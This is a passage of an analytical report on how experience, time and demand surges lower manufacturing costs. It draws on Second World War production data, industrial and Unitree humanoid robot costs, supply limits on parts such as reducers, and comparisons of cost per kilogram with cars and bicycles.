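Experience and time were still correlated in wartime, at between 0.59 and 0.86 depending on the dataset, compared with more than 0.9 in an earlier study of the chemical industry. These correlations are low enough to estimate the effects of experience and time separately, though not very precisely.

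### What experience and time each contributed

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or production lines, of which 124 are aircraft, 23 are Ford products and five are ships. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

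For each dataset, they fitted the equation

change in log cost = −m − w · (change in log cumulative production)

Here w is the experience exponent, and m is the monthly decline that would have occurred without any added experience. They assumed that m and w were the same for every product in a dataset.

| Data | Average monthly decline | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Time's share of the decline |
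|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience mattered in all three datasets, but leaving time out of the equation exaggerated its effect. Current monthly output had almost no effect once the equation included experience and time, so economies of scale explain little here.

The learning rates for total costs and prices are low. At a rate of 7%, ten doublings of cumulative production would leave 48% of the original cost. Labour hours fell much faster, partly because most of the labour data come from aircraft factories, which were improving quickly. Firms may also have replaced workers with machines, which lowers hours per unit more than it lowers total cost.

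The equal split between experience and time is a rough average of imperfect estimates. The contract data consist of only seven series, and the effect of experience in them disappears if the model allows each branch its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had gained before the war. For aircraft, they assumed it was equal to about a fifth of wartime production. Other plausible guesses often increase the share of the cost reduction due to time, but not beyond about 70%.

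No monthly data on research were available, so research that expanded with production counts as experience in the estimates. Wartime designs were also unusually stable, because factories made standard aircraft and separate centres fitted the weapons, which changed more often. Learning could be slower in an industry that keeps redesigning its product, because some of the experience would no longer apply.

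### The arithmetic of a surge

Recall the product whose output had long grown by 30% a year, and whose cost had fallen by 8% a year, before output began to double every year. If s is the share of the old decline that was due to time, the new rate of decline is

new rate = old rate · [s + (1 − s) · ln 2 / ln 1.3]

Both rates are continuously compounded. The ratio of the logarithms is 2.64, so the part of the cost decline due to experience becomes 2.64 times as fast, and the rest does not change.

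| Share of the old decline due to time | New yearly decline | Cost after five years of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% of the starting cost |
| 33% | 16% | 48% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% |
| 60% | 13% | 55% |
| All | 8% | 66% |

Cost takes several years to reach its new yearly rate of decline, because cumulative production still includes everything made before the surge. Cumulative production grows by 46% in the first year of doubled output and 63% in the second, and its growth doesn't reach 93% until the fifth. Even if experience caused all of the cost reduction, cost would fall by about 11.5% in the first year rather than 20%. The last column allows for this delay.

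The wartime split between experience and time may also not apply to the years before a surge. Experience contributes more when production grows faster, and Lafond and colleagues measured its contribution during very fast growth. If experience and time contribute equally during the surge, experience must have accounted for only a little over a quarter of the earlier decline in costs. The yearly decline would increase from 8% to about 12%, not 14%.

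Either way, a surge of this size would make costs fall noticeably faster, but by far less than the fitted learning rate of 20% implies. The effect also depends on the product, since Lafond and colleagues found that experience lowered costs much more for some wartime products than for others. They advise governments to check a product's own history before paying to expand production.

### How fast output can grow

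In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared how fast output grew before and after six demand shocks. A growth multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
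| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber and drones. Rubber started from almost nothing, so it could grow very fast, though building the industry still took four years. The drone figure is hard to reconcile with the report's description of production rising from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, since growth of 32% a year could hardly have achieved that so quickly. The multipliers may cover a broader group of drones.

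For a product whose output grows by 30% a year, the range gives multipliers of 1.8 to 2.9, so the doubling assumed above is within what happened in past surges. If experience and time had contributed equally to the earlier decline, cost would eventually fall by 13 to 19% a year.

Growth of this kind cannot start until factories are built or converted. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. During that time, cumulative production and any savings that depend on it would grow little faster than before.

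The wartime cases could be too optimistic or too pessimistic as a guide. Governments could require car factories to make tanks, which private buyers can't do. But demand for machines that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any of these wartime surges did.

American aircraft production in the Second World War shows that estimates of industrial capacity can be far too low. In 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 planes. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to make them, but it made about twice that number in 1944 alone.

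### Aircraft plants under pressure

Lafond and colleagues have a strong case that the war, not low cost, determined how many weapons the United States bought. Their case that cost did not affect which firms made them is weaker, because they concede that a firm that performed well could expect more orders. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found signs of this in aircraft production. Plants with more accumulated experience than others had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months. An ordinary learning curve for these plants therefore partly reflects the government's preference for more productive ones.

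Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, which he grouped into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transport planes. He predicted demand on each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same type. Demand for fighters rose in 1943, for example, when commanders realised that bombers needed escorts. No single factory's efficiency caused that change, so any later productivity gain at a fighter plant probably came from the extra demand.

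Ilzetzki measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to a combination of labour and capital. He measured capital by each plant's floor space, adjusted for the hours the plant ran each week. In the 2023 version of the paper, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The appendix to the published version, *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), reports a gain of 0.5%, or 0.44% after controlling for cumulative production.

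Extra demand raised productivity more in plants that were already busy. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about 0.50% in plants with above-median use of their capital at the start of the war, and by 0.27% in plants below the median. Wright's law doesn't account for this difference because it ignores how heavily a plant uses its capital.

Ilzetzki's explanation is that pressure to produce more makes better methods more valuable. Aircraft plants typically paid 50% extra for overtime. If an hour of labour costs $1 at the normal rate, a method that saves an hour is worth $1 to a plant with spare capacity and $1.50 to one that relies on overtime. A method that costs $1.20 to introduce for each hour saved is therefore worth adopting only in the plant that relies on overtime. Productivity there can then stay higher after the pressure has passed.

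When demand rose, the busy plants were more likely to replace custom building with production lines and interchangeable parts, although Ilzetzki calls this evidence suggestive. Within six months of the rise, they also moved about 10% of their production hours to outside plants. Absenteeism rose less in plants where employees already worked long hours, which fits historical accounts of managers improving conditions to keep their workers.

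If this explanation is right, a surge in demand can change the learning curve as well as move a factory along it. A learning rate fitted to years without a surge would then underestimate how fast costs fall during one. Lafond and colleagues found no comparable effect of current output, but they looked at changes within the same month, whereas Ilzetzki followed plants for a year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Without the prediction from other production lines, Ilzetzki's estimate is close to zero, about 0.02%, so the result depends entirely on that method. He also cannot fully separate learning from economies of scale, because a rise in demand increases current and cumulative production together. Finally, he compares plants with each other, and a single busy plant can send work to outside firms more easily than it could if the whole economy were short of capacity.

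### Investment at the Liberty shipyards

The Liberty ships show that labour hours can fall for reasons other than learning. American yards had built some 2,500 of these cargo vessels by the end of 1944. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to experience. Thompson re-examined the case in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), using better data on the yards' equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning by doing, and that labour productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more capital.

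Investment is easily mistaken for learning. Suppose a shipyard triples its equipment per worker, and capital has a weight of one third in production, as Ilzetzki assumed for aircraft. Output per hour then rises by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, and hours per ship fall by 31%. If cumulative production doubled twice over the same period, an analyst with no record of the new equipment would report a learning rate of 17%, even if nobody had learned anything.

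Changes in quality can have the same effect. If a yard saves time by welding less well or inspecting less often, the hours per ship fall, but the buyer gets a worse ship.

Thompson's finding affects Lafond and colleagues' labour data more than their data on unit costs and contract prices, which should at least partly reflect the cost of new equipment. It also matters less for Ilzetzki, whose productivity measure includes capital. His estimate barely changes when he controls for investment in equipment, though floor space is a crude measure of what a plant contains.

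A 1945 study by Searle found that the rate of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of ship built in the same yard. Differences in the quality of management may explain this. If so, a surge in demand that forces buyers to use less capable manufacturers could slow the average decline in costs.

### Falling costs and rising prices

Weapons became cheaper during the war while most other prices rose. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*, give inflation as 5% in 1941, 10% in 1942 and an average of 6% a year for the rest of the war. Contract prices fell by about 9% a year. With 6% inflation, that is a fall of about 14% a year relative to other prices.

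The exception was the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods. Its contract prices rose. Manufacturers had made such goods in large quantities before the war, so wartime orders added few doublings of cumulative production.

Arms makers could not take full advantage of the shortage because the government controlled their profits. It reimbursed most aircraft makers' audited costs and paid a fixed fee for each plane. By the end of the war, the law limited their markups to 4%. Officials also renegotiated contracts afterwards and recovered about $3 billion in excess profits from 118,000 of them. This kept prices close to costs but gave firms little financial reason to become more efficient, so they might have lowered costs faster under other contracts.

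Private buyers competing for scarce goods have no such protection. If a surge in demand lowers a product's manufacturing cost from $100 to $86 in a year, but the shortage lets sellers raise their gross margin from 10% to 50%, the price rises from $111 to $172. Buyers of polysilicon in the mid-2000s and of computer memory in 2025 and 2026 also faced rising prices while production grew.

A surge in demand can raise manufacturing costs as well as margins. During the war, the government rationed materials and froze wages at their March 1942 levels unless it approved an increase. Without such controls, expanding factories would bid against one another for workers and parts, and the higher wages and prices could cancel the savings from experience until suppliers had expanded too.

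## Industrial and humanoid robots: prices, parts and thin data

An industrial explosion would need robots more than any other product, but public figures on their cost are scarce and usually combine different types of machines. Forecasters have still assigned robots learning rates as high as 50%, which would halve their cost with each doubling of cumulative production.

### The claim that robot costs halve

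The 50% figure comes from ARK Invest, an American fund manager specialising in new technologies. ARK's *Industrial Robot Cost Decline* (2017) forecast that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 in 2015 dollars by 2025, a fall of roughly 65%. The Boston Consulting Group expected $24,000, because it thought material costs would slow the decline. ARK published its price history as charts, without the underlying data. Korus updated the analysis in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (2017), which also forecast sales of 3.4 million robots in 2025, up from roughly 380,000 in 2017.

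Sales reached less than a fifth of that. Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), the industry's trade body. Most industrial robots are programmable arms.

ARK's price forecast was wrong too. In January 2026, IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the value of a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. The latest annual count at the time, from IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), was 542,000 robots in 2024. If both figures refer to the same year, the average robot cost about $30,800. That is roughly $23,000 in 2015 dollars, because American consumer prices rose by about a third from 2015 to 2024. This is more than twice ARK's forecast and close to the Boston Consulting Group's.

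Disappointing sales explain only part of the error. Factories installed roughly 3.7 million robots from 2017 to 2024, and about 4.6 million were in operation at the end of 2024. Cumulative production, which includes scrapped robots, probably doubled once or twice over that period. At a learning rate of 50%, the price should have fallen by 50 to 75%. ARK's figures imply a starting price of about $31,000, so the price actually fell by about 26%, and the learning rate was between 14 and 26%.

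Even that range is uncertain. Deloitte projects revenue of $21 billion from a million industrial robots in 2030, almost twice the 2024 level. That implies 2024 revenue of about $11 billion, or $20,000 per robot, which is about $15,000 in 2015 dollars. On those figures, the real price has halved since ARK's forecast, and the learning rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. IFR's total is probably more reliable because IFR collects its data from manufacturers, but a disagreement of a third over the average price makes learning rates hard to estimate precisely.

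ARK's 50% learning rate may also have little to do with experience. Korus writes that robot prices fell by roughly half in a decade while the gross margins of listed robot makers stayed fairly stable, which suggests that costs fell too. But robot arms are an old product, and their cumulative production may double only once in ten years. In that case the learning rate equals the decade's price decline, whatever caused it. Cheaper electronics would count as learning, as would a weaker yen, since several of the largest makers are Japanese. As with milk, slow growth in production inflates the fitted learning rate, so the 50% is a poor guide to a period of very fast growth.

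The average price also depends on who makes the robots. IFR reports that Chinese manufacturers' share of their home market rose from about 28% to 57% in a decade. If their robots are cheaper, the world average price falls as they gain customers, even if no model's price changes.

ARK Invest's *ARK Disrupt Issue 169* makes a weaker comparison, between the price a company charged its customers and a research group's cost target for a new design. It infers a decline of 20% a year from the $25,000 price of Baxter, a two-armed robot from 2012, and the $5,000 for which researchers at Berkeley had suggested they could build a two-armed robot.

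### What Unitree's humanoids cost to make

The best public figures on humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, come from Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that shipped more of them than anyone else in 2025. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026) is the prospectus for its listing in Shanghai. An earlier draft, filed in March 2026, reports humanoid sales and costs separately, and dividing them by the number sold gives these averages:

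| Period | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Average cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 82,300 | 68% |
| January–September 2025 | 3,551 | 167,600 | 62,200 | 63% |

Unitree's average price fell by 72%, from about $85,000 to $24,000, while its average cost fell by only 15%, from about $10,600 to $9,000. If Unitree had kept its 2023 margin, it would still have charged about 504,000 yuan per robot in 2025.

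Unitree warns that the five robots it sold in 2023 are a poor basis for comparison, because humanoids were scarce and it could charge high prices. From 2024 to the first nine months of 2025, the price fell by 36% and the cost by 24%. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales grew from 415 to 3,966 over the same period, or 3.3 doublings. That gives a learning rate of 13% for the price and 8% for the cost.

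Full-year 2025 results barely change these rates. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan on shipments of more than 5,500, or an average price of about 158,000 yuan. At the 63.18% gross margin reported in 郑's *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026), the average cost was about 58,000 yuan.

Much of the fall in cost may come from a switch to smaller robots. Unitree's original humanoid, the H1, is full-size, but since 2024 most of the company's humanoid sales have been of the medium-sized G1, which costs less to make. Suppose an H1 costs 100,000 yuan to make and a G1 costs 60,000. If the G1's share of sales rises from 50% to 95%, the average cost falls from 80,000 to 62,000 yuan, even though the cost of making each model hasn't changed. That drop is nearly as large as the one in the table. Unitree says it also reduced the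 cost of making each product, but the published averages don't show by how much.

Counting only humanoids understates Unitree's experience, because they share parts with its four-legged robots, of which it had sold more than 30,000 since 2022. If both kinds count equally, cumulative sales grew by only 1.4 doublings, and the same fall in cost implies a learning rate of 18%. A reasonable range for the company's humanoids is therefore 8 to 18%, or less if the G1's smaller size explains most of the saving.

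Unitree's four-legged robots have a longer record than its humanoids. Their average cost fell by 46% from 2022 to the first nine months of 2025, from 22,300 to 12,100 yuan, while their price fell by only 30%. Counting only sales from 2022 onwards, the learning rate is 15% for cost and 9% for price. The true rate for cost is higher, because Unitree has sold these robots since 2017, so its cumulative sales doubled fewer times after 2022 than this count implies. If it had sold 3,000 before 2022, the rate would be 21%. Price fell faster than cost for humanoids but more slowly than cost for four-legged robots, so a curve based on prices would give the wrong learning rate for cost in both cases.

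Unitree's overall gross margin rose to almost 60% even though its margin on humanoids fell. The overall margin rose because four-legged robots became more profitable and because humanoids, which have the higher margin, grew from 2% to about half of sales. This undermines a common reading of Unitree's accounts. In *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, Hernández Dalas (2026) infers a real cost advantage from the rise in overall margin during a sharp fall in humanoid prices. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* treats the same fall in price as an experience curve like that of solar panels. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the cost of making humanoids fell by around 40% in one year, well above the 24% in Unitree's accounts.

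### Cheaper robots or simpler ones

Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan, or about $4,300. This is less than half the average cost of the humanoids the company sold in 2025, so the R1 Air must be a much simpler machine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts humanoids at $50,000 to $500,000 and industrial arms at $20,000 to $150,000.

Robots have no accepted unit of useful work, whereas solar panels can be compared by the watt and batteries by the kilowatt-hour. A humanoid that dances and one that can load a machine for eight hours both count as one robot. Denain and Rivière point out that most current humanoids can do little useful work and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. If useful work requires stronger joints and better hands, the average price of a humanoid could rise as sales grow, even while every part gets cheaper.

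Unitree's margins leave plenty of room for price cuts without further learning. At its 2025 cost, it could charge about 77,000 yuan, half its average price that year, and still earn a gross margin of 25%. Its margin is already shrinking. An automated summary in IT之家's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026) puts the company-wide gross margin at 54% for the first nine months of 2026, nearly six points lower than a year earlier. If unit cost and the mix of products didn't change, that implies prices fell by about an eighth. Unitree can't give up its whole gross margin because it also has to cover research, which took 19% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

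Practice on the assembly line can save Unitree relatively little. In the first nine months of 2025, materials made up 80% of its production costs, labour 8% and factory overheads 12%. Even a fully automated line would save at most 8%, before paying for the machines. Unitree made nearly 25,000 robots in those nine months with machinery that had cost only about 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) in total. Most of the expensive equipment belongs to its suppliers, so the cost of a robot depends largely on what the suppliers learn.

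### What a tenfold rise in output would do

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. If output of both rose tenfold in a year, humanoids would move much further along their learning curve than arms:

| | Humanoids | Robotic arms |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2025 | 16,000 | 570,000 |
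| Cumulative production by the end of 2025 | about 21,000 | at least 5 million |
| Output in the next year after a tenfold rise | 160,000 | 5.7 million |
| Doublings of cumulative production in that year | 3.1 | at most 1.1 |
| Fall in cost at a 20% learning rate | 50% | at most 22% |

The total for humanoids assumes that output quadrupled each year before 2025. The 5 million figure for arms is IFR's count of robots in operation, and the number ever made is higher. If 7 million have been made, the tenfold rise leads to 0.9 doublings and a 17% fall in cost.

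Humanoids lose this advantage quickly. If output stayed at 160,000 for a second year, cumulative production would not quite double again. Production has also grown since 2025. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. AgiBot, the largest maker that quarter, had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about as many as all makers worldwide had built by the end of 2025.

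The count of arms is uncertain. Global Times' *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan* (2026) quotes official statistics that China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. That implies about 616,000 in the first nine months of 2025, more than IFR's figure for installations worldwide in the whole year. The two figures must cover different machines. If the total is larger than IFR's figures suggest, and past output was larger too, a surge in production would lower the cost of arms even less.

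### Actuators and reducers

An actuator moves a joint. It usually combines a motor, a reducer, bearings, electronics and an encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's position. Hernández Dalas cites a McKinsey estimate that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Unitree makes its own motors and reducers, and its purchases are consistent with that estimate. In the first nine months of 2025, 48% of its spending on materials went on mechanical parts such as castings and machined metal. Raw metals and other basic materials accounted for only 1%, though its suppliers also buy metal. The closest figure in its accounts to a price history for actuators is the 46% fall in the cost of its four-legged robots.

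Motors spin fast but with little force. A reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière put the number in a humanoid at 20 to 40 and describe three types:

- Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thigh.
- Cycloidal reducers, in which a lobed disc rolls inside a ring of pins, are common in elbows.
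- Strain wave reducers, in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns, fit into tight spaces such as wrists.

Reducers are the closest thing to a limit on humanoid production. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in a typical humanoid. This shows how many humanoids current factories could supply if nobody else bought the part:

| Part | Humanoids per year |
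|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The real limits are lower, because makers of industrial arms also need reducers. More dexterous hands, with many small joints, would lower them further. If such hands tripled the reducers in each robot, the limit of 500,000 would fall to about 170,000. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at a yearly rate of 64,000. But Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a demand shock could raise output by 10 to 30 times.

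The same figures show why many doublings in the cumulative production of humanoids lead to few doublings for their parts. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid uses six planetary reducers and that the world makes about 3 million of them a year. Raising annual humanoid production from 16,000 to 160,000 would require another 864,000 planetary reducers, equal to 29% of current world output. For strain wave reducers, the increase would be 14%. If manufacturers had made 3 million planetary reducers a year for ten years, the extra orders would raise their cumulative production by less than 3% in the first year, while cumulative production of humanoids would double three times. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost of planetary reducers would fall by less than 1%.

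Reducer prices are harder to trace than output because makers sell many sizes and grades, often under private contracts. Japanese companies, notably Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, long dominated the market. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese rivals are now expanding aggressively and accepting lower margins, so part of any recent price cut reflects competition rather than cheaper production.

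Arm prices give a rough upper limit on how fast reducers have become cheaper. If reducers make up a third of an arm's cost, a 90% fall in their price would have cut that cost by 30%. IFR's figures imply that arm prices have fallen 26% in real terms since ARK's first forecast, so reducer prices must have fallen by less than 90% unless other parts became more expensive.

Slow progress would not be surprising, because strain wave gearing dates from the 1950s and its makers have had decades to refine it. They still have to cut and harden steel to within micrometres. A smaller gear cannot carry the same load as a large one, so they can't gain from shrinking reducers the way chipmakers gain from fitting more transistors on a wafer. However, Denain and Rivière note that reducer factories need no clean rooms, which should make them much easier to expand than chip factories.

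### Lidar

Lidar prices have fallen much faster. A lidar sensor measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and robots use it to navigate. CSET lists one or two lidar sensors on a typical mobile robot, but says humanoids see mainly with cameras.

Around 2010, a lidar made by the American company Velodyne for self-driving cars cost about $75,000. In late 2024, the Chinese maker Hesai announced one for less than $200. At a learning rate of 20%, a fall of that size would take almost 27 doublings of cumulative production, or an increase of about a hundred million times. Lidar production has grown far less than that.

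The two sensors are very different. Velodyne's had 64 lasers that workers had to align, and it spun to scan in every direction. Newer designs put many lasers and detectors on chips, and a typical car lidar scans only the area ahead. Competition among Chinese makers has probably also reduced margins. Practice at building Velodyne's sensor could not have brought its cost down to $200. Engineers had to replace it with something a chip factory could make, and carmakers had to promise enough orders to justify the work.

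Robot makers got most of the saving on lidar from the car industry, and they have little left to gain from further price cuts. A $200 lidar would account for about 2% of the $9,000 that an average Unitree humanoid cost to make in 2025.

### Roller screws, force sensors and batteries

Some humanoids move their limbs with a planetary roller screw, which turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load, so a compact screw can exert a large force. Established makers include the European firms Ewellix and Rollvis. Grinding the threads precisely is slow. Demand has come mostly from specialised machines, so humanoids could double production of this part several times. Designers can avoid the screws by using rotary joints throughout.

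Force and torque sensors detect how hard a robot is pushing or twisting. Many contain a piece of metal that bends slightly under load and gauges that measure the bending. Each sensor needs its own calibration. ATI Industrial Automation, an American company, is a long-established maker. A robot can also estimate force from the current in its motors, which costs almost nothing but is less accurate, especially when friction in the reducer makes small forces hard to detect. Leaving out dedicated sensors makes a robot cheaper even if the price of the sensors has not fallen.

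Roller screws and force sensors lack a published price record long enough to fit a learning rate. Their makers have so far sold to small markets, so their cumulative output can double more times than that of motor or battery makers. Denain and Rivière caution that public data on these parts are scarce and that their own estimates of current output are probably too low.

By contrast, a million humanoids would use far too few batteries to affect the industry-wide learning curve. With a 2-kilowatt-hour pack each, they would use 0.1% of the roughly 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries the world makes a year. They would also use too few cameras to affect the learning curve for cameras, since factories make about 7 billion a year. At the 2026 average battery price of $117 per kilowatt-hour, a 2-kilowatt-hour pack would cost $234, though a small custom pack for a robot would cost more.

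Parts shared with cars and phones have already gone through their early doublings of production, so robot makers pay the lower price from the start. This makes the first humanoids cheaper but leaves less room for later savings. If such parts make up 40% of a humanoid's cost and the other 60% gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of humanoid production, three doublings lower the total cost by 29%. The reduction would be 49% if every part got 20% cheaper with each doubling. The shared parts may still get cheaper, but at a pace set by the car and phone industries.

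## Cars: cost per kilogram as a benchmark for mass-produced robots

Humanoids have too short a production history to give a reliable learning rate, so some forecasters compare them with cars, which factories already make by the tens of millions. Benjamin Todd makes this comparison in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) and estimates that a humanoid could eventually cost as little as $1,000 to $2,000 to make.

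### From $100,000 to $2,000

Todd starts with an ordinary learning curve. He assumes that a humanoid costs about $100,000 and that factories make perhaps 10,000 a year. He uses a learning rate of 20%, which is the usual figure for solar panels and a middle value among estimates for various industries, which run from 5 to 40%. If production grows a thousandfold (ten doublings), the cost falls to about $10,000, roughly what he thinks a car costs to make.

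A humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks its cost could plausibly fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control remain hard to make.

At a learning rate of 20%, cutting the cost from $10,000 to $2,000 would take seven more doublings. Todd expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year, and at that output his learning curve alone gives a cost of about $2,500. The two methods agree well only at his learning rate; at 15%, the curve gives $6,700.

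Todd's starting cost is also uncertain. It falls within Goldman Sachs's 2024 estimate of $30,000 to $150,000, but eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* warns against treating that estimate as current. Unitree's humanoids cost about $9,000 each to make in 2025, already less than Todd expected after ten doublings, but most of them are small and can do little useful work.

### Yearly output and cumulative output

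Todd counts doublings of yearly output, as in Goddard's law, rather than doublings of cumulative production, as in Wright's law. The two methods give the same answer if output has always grown at the same rate. For example, if output doubles every year, cumulative production stays at about twice the latest year's output, so both grow a thousandfold in ten years.

Todd's method and Wright's law give different answers when growth speeds up or stops. Suppose manufacturers have built 20,000 humanoids, 10,000 of them in the past year, and output then quadruples every year. After five years, yearly output has doubled ten times, so Todd's method gives a cost of $10,700. Cumulative production has doubled only 9.4 times, so Wright's law gives $12,200. If output then stays level for ten years, the cost remains at $10,700 under Todd's method but falls to about $6,100 under Wright's law.

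The difference is larger for older products. If makers have built 7 million robotic arms and now make 570,000 a year, a thousandfold rise in yearly output would double the cumulative total only 6.4 times in the first year. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost would fall to 24% of its starting level rather than 11%. The same applies to the gears and motors in humanoids, which are also old products.

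Yearly output does matter in car manufacturing. Meyer's *Toyota's British Influence* describes a cost curve that the economists Maxcy and Silberston drew for British car makers, each of which then built 50,000 to 200,000 vehicles a year. The curve showed that they could save a great deal through economies of scale by doubling or tripling their yearly volume.

### What a kilogram of machine costs

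Todd assumes that a car costs $10,000 to make and weighs 1,500 kilograms, or $6.70 per kilogram, which is low for most markets. A compact car that sells for $23,000 and weighs 1,350 kilograms costs about $14 per kilogram to make, if the factory cost is 80% of the retail price. *Upgrading Through Innovation* (Haustein, 1982) gives a price of $6.76 per kilogram for the 1981 Ford Escort, or about $24 adjusted for inflation, which implies a manufacturing cost of about $19. China's cheapest electric cars come closer to Todd's figure, since some sell for less than $10,000 and weigh about 1,200 kilograms.

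Electric bicycles show how much the cost per kilogram can vary within one type of product. In a 2025 regulation on Chinese imports, the European Commission reports that a sample of EU manufacturers spent €1,786 to make each bicycle. Chinese manufacturers exported theirs to nearby countries at average prices of €210 to €650. BikeRadar's *EU extends Chinese import duties to safeguard ebike industry* cites a trade association's figure of €298 for Chinese bicycles that entered the EU. The association doubts that such cheap bicycles can meet EU technical rules, and the Commission considers the prices unfairly low, so they may not cover the full cost of a comparable bicycle.

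The table compares these with other machines. The weights are typical values, and the prices of the washing machine, drone and phone are round retail figures, which include the margins of manufacturers and shops.

| Machine | Cost or price | Weight | Per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | $500 (retail price) | 70 kg | $7 |
| Chinese electric bicycle | $320 (import price) | 25 kg | $13 |
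| Compact car | $18,400 (cost) | 1,350 kg | $14 |
| European electric bicycle | $1,930 (cost) | 25 kg | $77 |
| Unitree humanoid, 2025 | $9,000 (cost) | 35 kg | $260 |
| Small camera drone | $300 (retail price) | 0.25 kg | $1,200 |
| Smartphone | $800 (retail price) | 0.17 kg | $4,700 |

Each stage of processing adds value without adding weight. In Haustein's figures for West German exports in 1980, raw materials sold for 0.13 marks per kilogram, semi-finished goods for 0.63, more finished goods for 2.03 and final products for 11.42. Electronics were worth far more per kilogram, and their price rose with each generation, from $53 for vacuum tubes to $109 for transistors and $265 for integrated circuits.

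Production volume also affects cost per kilogram. AllAboutLean's *The Benefits of Mass Production* compares cars with motorboats and a 160-horsepower light aircraft, and argues that cars are, if anything, the most complex of the three. Yet such an aircraft sells new for more than $400,000 and weighs less than 800 kilograms empty, which is over $500 per kilogram. Stricter safety requirements explain some of the difference from cars, but small production runs probably explain much of it. Humanoids could therefore become much cheaper per kilogram as output grows.

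Weight is only a rough guide to cost. The economist Lashkaripour found in trade data that heavier versions of a product generally cost more to make, but road bicycles are an exception, because their buyers pay for lightness. A walking robot has to carry its own weight, so its designers may also prefer expensive light parts. A product can become cheaper while its price per kilogram rises. According to Haustein, the price of an electronic calculator fell from $602 in the early 1960s to $62 in the mid-1970s. Its weight fell faster, from about 23 kilograms to 150 grams, so the price per kilogram rose from $26 to $413.

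### The cost of a 60- to 80-kilogram robot

At $14 to $19 per kilogram, a robot of 60 to 80 kilograms would cost about $840 to $1,520. At the rate for European electric bicycles it would cost $4,600 to $6,200, and at Unitree's 2025 rate $16,000 to $21,000. The phone's rate makes no sense for a whole robot, but it may be about right for the computer and some of the sensors.

Different rates for different parts give a better estimate. Suppose a 70-kilogram robot contains:

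- 1 kilogram of electronics at half the phone's retail price per kilogram, or $2,350
- 30 kilograms of actuators at the European bicycle's rate, or $2,310
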